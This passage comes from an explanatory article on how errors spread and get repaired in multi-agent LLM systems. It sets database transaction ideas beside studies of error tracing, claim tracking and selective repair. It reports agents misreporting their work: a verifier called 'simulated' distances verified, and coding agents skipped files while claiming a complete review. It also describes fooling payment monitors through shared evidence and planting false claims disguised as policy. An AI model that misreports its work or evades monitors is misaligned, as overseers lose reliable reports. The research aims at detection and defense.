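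The rule doesn't help if A never notices the mistake. A finishes normally and commits the timeout of 30, which guarantees that the value is permanent but not that it is correct. The rule then allows B to read it.

After that, Gray explains, only another transaction can change the result. An employer that has underpaid someone, for example, has to make another payment. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as Gray's examples of operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. A new transaction can correct the timeout, but the retry delay and the alarm stay wrong until somebody finds them.

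Gray describes an early proposal by Davies and Bjork for a system that could find everything built on an error and correct it. The system would keep every past value and a record of which transactions had relied on which. The bookkeeping and expected slowness put most people off, and another researcher showed that the dependency records grow exponentially. Agents make far fewer changes than a busy database processes, so the idea may be more practical for them.

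### How far do errors travel?

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through recorded runs of six multi-agent systems. For each failed run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, the route it took and the controls that could have acted on it.

They prepared 203 runs from two public collections and completed 96. Twenty were pilot runs that covered the range of lengths, and the rest came from the first batches they processed, so this is not a random sample. They excluded one run because its answer was correct, which left 95. Separate copies of Claude each read one run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. No human coded a sample for comparison. In 88 of the runs, people had earlier marked the decisive mistake, and Claude's starting point was within one step of it 59% of the time. The two labels are defined slightly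 differently, so they needn't agree exactly.

The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run and made five hops before it surfaced, where a hop is one reuse of the wrong information. The range was two to eight. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed:

- In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its context and never mentioned it.
- In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.
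- In seven runs, an agent acted on the evidence, but the run failed anyway.

So in 60 of the 68 runs, or 88%, the evidence had reached an agent that made no use of it.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief. This result is weakened by the study including only failed runs, since a run in which the agents removed the error would often have succeeded and been left out. Wang and colleagues did find errors that agents had repaired before a different error made the run fail.

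The coding also covered which controls could have reached each error:

| Control | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A task contract, fixed at the start, that states the goal and limits | 67% |
| Rechecking a belief against the outside world before acting on it | 43% |
| A rule that stops a stalled run | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
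| Tests | 21% |
| A coordination protocol | 19% |

Coordination protocols rank last in this table at 19%, but that figure is a poor estimate of what locks can do. The category also includes rules for messages and roles, and in 92 of the 95 runs no agent touched a shared or outside system, so a lock had little to protect. The percentages are also judgments made from the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place to test them.

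Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agents would have restarted with the same fault.

### Checking a change before others can use it

A team can require each change to pass a check before it commits. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agent's whole task as a unit that commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves every rule about what the data means. Otherwise the software reverses or compensates for what the agent did. *Cordon* (2026) works in a similar way:

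1. While the agent works, the software records its reversible changes and holds back outside effects such as emails.
2. At the end, the software checks the task as a whole.
3. If the task passes, the changes become permanent and the approved effects go out. After that, ordinary recovery no longer works on them.

For the payment program, the check might require a timeout between 1,000 and 60,000 milliseconds. It would reject 30 but accept 3,000, although both are wrong. Reid and colleagues note that checking is easiest in software engineering, where programs can verify the output and errors appear quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work.

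A language model can judge things that a fixed rule can't, but it also misses errors. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials and a plausible wrong value in only 59%. In another study they cite, coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. A harness can detect skipped files by logging which ones the reviewer opened.

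How much a second reviewer adds depends on how often it catches what the first one missed. The chance that an error gets past both is

P(both miss it) = P(the first misses it) × P(the second misses it, given that the first did)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors get past both. That rises to 16% if the second reviewer misses 80% of the errors that the first missed. In Zanolini's study of AI monitors that approve payments, every reliable way to fool the monitors worked through a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes.

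### Tracing each claim to its source

Xie and colleagues, whose contagion model describes how a false claim spreads, also built a defense against it. Their software intercepts every message between agents:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a graph of earlier claims that records where each came from and whether the software has confirmed it.
3. A claim that follows from confirmed ones passes. A claim that contradicts them goes back to the sender with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
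4. The remaining claims are uncertain. A light mode forwards them with a warning label. A balanced mode looks up evidence for those that come from agents with a lot of influence, such as coordinators, and a strict mode does so for all of them.

After a set number of failed rewrites, the software drops a contradicted claim so that the team can continue.

Xie and colleagues tested this with three multi-agent frameworks and deliberately planted false claims. Some were plain, and others came disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table averages all of them:

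| Defense | Final result free of the claim | Usable result, free of the claim | Tokens per such result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Guardrail that blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Tracing, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Tracing, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Tracing, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

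The third column matters because the guardrail kept most false claims out of the final result but replaced whole messages with a placeholder, so the team could seldom finish its work. Tracing removes a single claim and leaves the rest of the message.

The 89% figure is an average. The light mode stopped about 86% of disguised claims overall, but in one framework, LangGraph, it stopped only 58.3% of the claims disguised as policy. Plain false claims are closer to an honest mistake, and they rarely reached the final result in most of the tests without any defense.

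Blocking false claims was essential. When Xie and colleagues let the software detect them but not send them back, 3.1% of runs ended free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without any defense. That version also used more tokens than the others in the same comparison. This matches the recorded failures, where agents noticed problems but kept the false belief.

The defense probably slows an error more than it stops it. In LangGraph, the light mode lowered β, the estimated chance that a claim passes from one agent to another, from 0.42 to 0.07. The share of agents that had adopted the claim by the end fell from 80% to 18%. But βρ(A) was still 0.12, while δ, the rate at which agents drop the claim, was zero. By Xie and colleagues' growth condition, the claim would keep spreading in a longer run.

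They give no rate of false alarms for runs without a planted error, but they did test the small model that decides whether a claim follows from confirmed ones. It wrongly passed 2.3% of the claims that didn't follow. If a false claim enters the graph as confirmed this way, it will be used to support later claims that agree with it. Similarly, He and Yu point out that recording what a database result depended on doesn't make the result valid.

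### Repairing only the work that relied on the error

A cascading abort discards everything that used a withdrawn result. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective repair, which resembles the one Davies and Bjork proposed for databases. The *Dittany* software, published in October, draws a graph of the results a job needs, with an arrow from each result to the work that uses it. It also gives every result conditions to meet, derived partly from the user's request.

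In the Dittany example, a family wants a seven-day trip for at most $3,000. One agent chooses the cities, another collects lodging and transport options, and a third assembles an itinerary with $2,880 of lodging and $720 of transport. Each price is correct, but the total is $600 over budget. Dittany keeps the route and the transport, which leaves $2,280 for lodging. None of the collected lodging options suits both the family and that budget, so Dittany orders more research. The agents find lodging for $1,980, which brings the trip to $2,700.

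If a result passes its checks but later proves wrong, Dittany rechecks the finished work that used it. In the payment program, the retry delay and the alarm would fail the recheck once the timeout changed to 30,000, and agents would redo both. An agent that had read the same file only for a server address could keep its work.

Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 9,000 tasks in 30 existing applications, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

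| Method | Tasks completed correctly | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0% | |
| Go back to an earlier state and rerun | 58.2% | 36% |
| Write a critique and try again | 63.5% | 56% |
| Dittany, repairing only the current action | 52.5% | 3% |
| Dittany, repairing only the plan | 69.2% | 42% |
| Dittany, both | 84.8% | 18% |

Rerunning from an earlier state barely helped, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that restarting often repeats the original fault. Repairing only the current action did worse than no repair, so a local fix can apparently do harm when the cause is elsewhere.

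Dittany raised 4,257 alarms, of which 499 (about 12%) were false. It missed the failure in 21% of the runs that had one. It completed 2,838 tasks that had failed without it and failed 431 that had succeeded without it, though some of those reversals may only reflect normal variation between runs.

The gains were uneven. A stock-analysis application rose from 3% to 99%, largely because its reports had kept leaving out a required figure, but four applications got worse. Developers can give Dittany application-specific checks and repair templates, which may explain part of its lead over the other methods. The experiments measure overall success, so they don't show how often Dittany finds every piece of finished work that relied on a bad result.

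Repair is riskier when the work affects live services, because running a step again may repeat a payment or a booking. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which agents duplicated 28% of such actions. The rate fell to 4% when every request carried a key that let the service recognize a repeat.

### How often should a team check?

Checking every change can create a queue of its own. A reviewer that needs two minutes per change can handle 30 an hour, but sixteen agents that each finish a change every 20 minutes produce 48. Lin saw such a queue at Cursor, which removed its single integrator and chose to tolerate some errors. More reviewers can split the work, but two changes can pass separately and still fail together, so someone also has to check the combined version.

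Checking later lets more work build on an error. When Xie and colleagues corrected a false claim at step 2 of a run, one round of work already contained it, compared with 3.9 rounds when they corrected it at step 6.

A simple calculation shows how the two costs balance. Suppose a team checks its work after every k changes. Each check takes c minutes, each change has a small chance p of being wrong, and redoing a change that relied on an error takes r minutes. If every later change relies on the error, an average of (k − 1)/2 changes will have piled up on it by the next check. The cost per change is then

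c/k + p × r × (k − 1)/2

With c = 10, p = 0.05 and r = 10, this gives:

| Changes between checks | Checking, minutes per change | Rework, minutes per change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 5.25 |

The interval that minimizes checking and rework combined is about √(2c/(pr)), or six changes here. It gets shorter when errors are more common or harder to repair. For an email or a bank transfer, r is effectively unlimited, so each one needs a check before it goes out. The formula assumes that a check catches every error, and it overestimates the rework when many of the later changes are unrelated to the faulty one.

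A team also doesn't have to check all its agents equally. The balanced version of Xie and colleagues' defense, which concentrates on influential agents, did almost as well as the strict version and used 46% fewer tokens per usable result.
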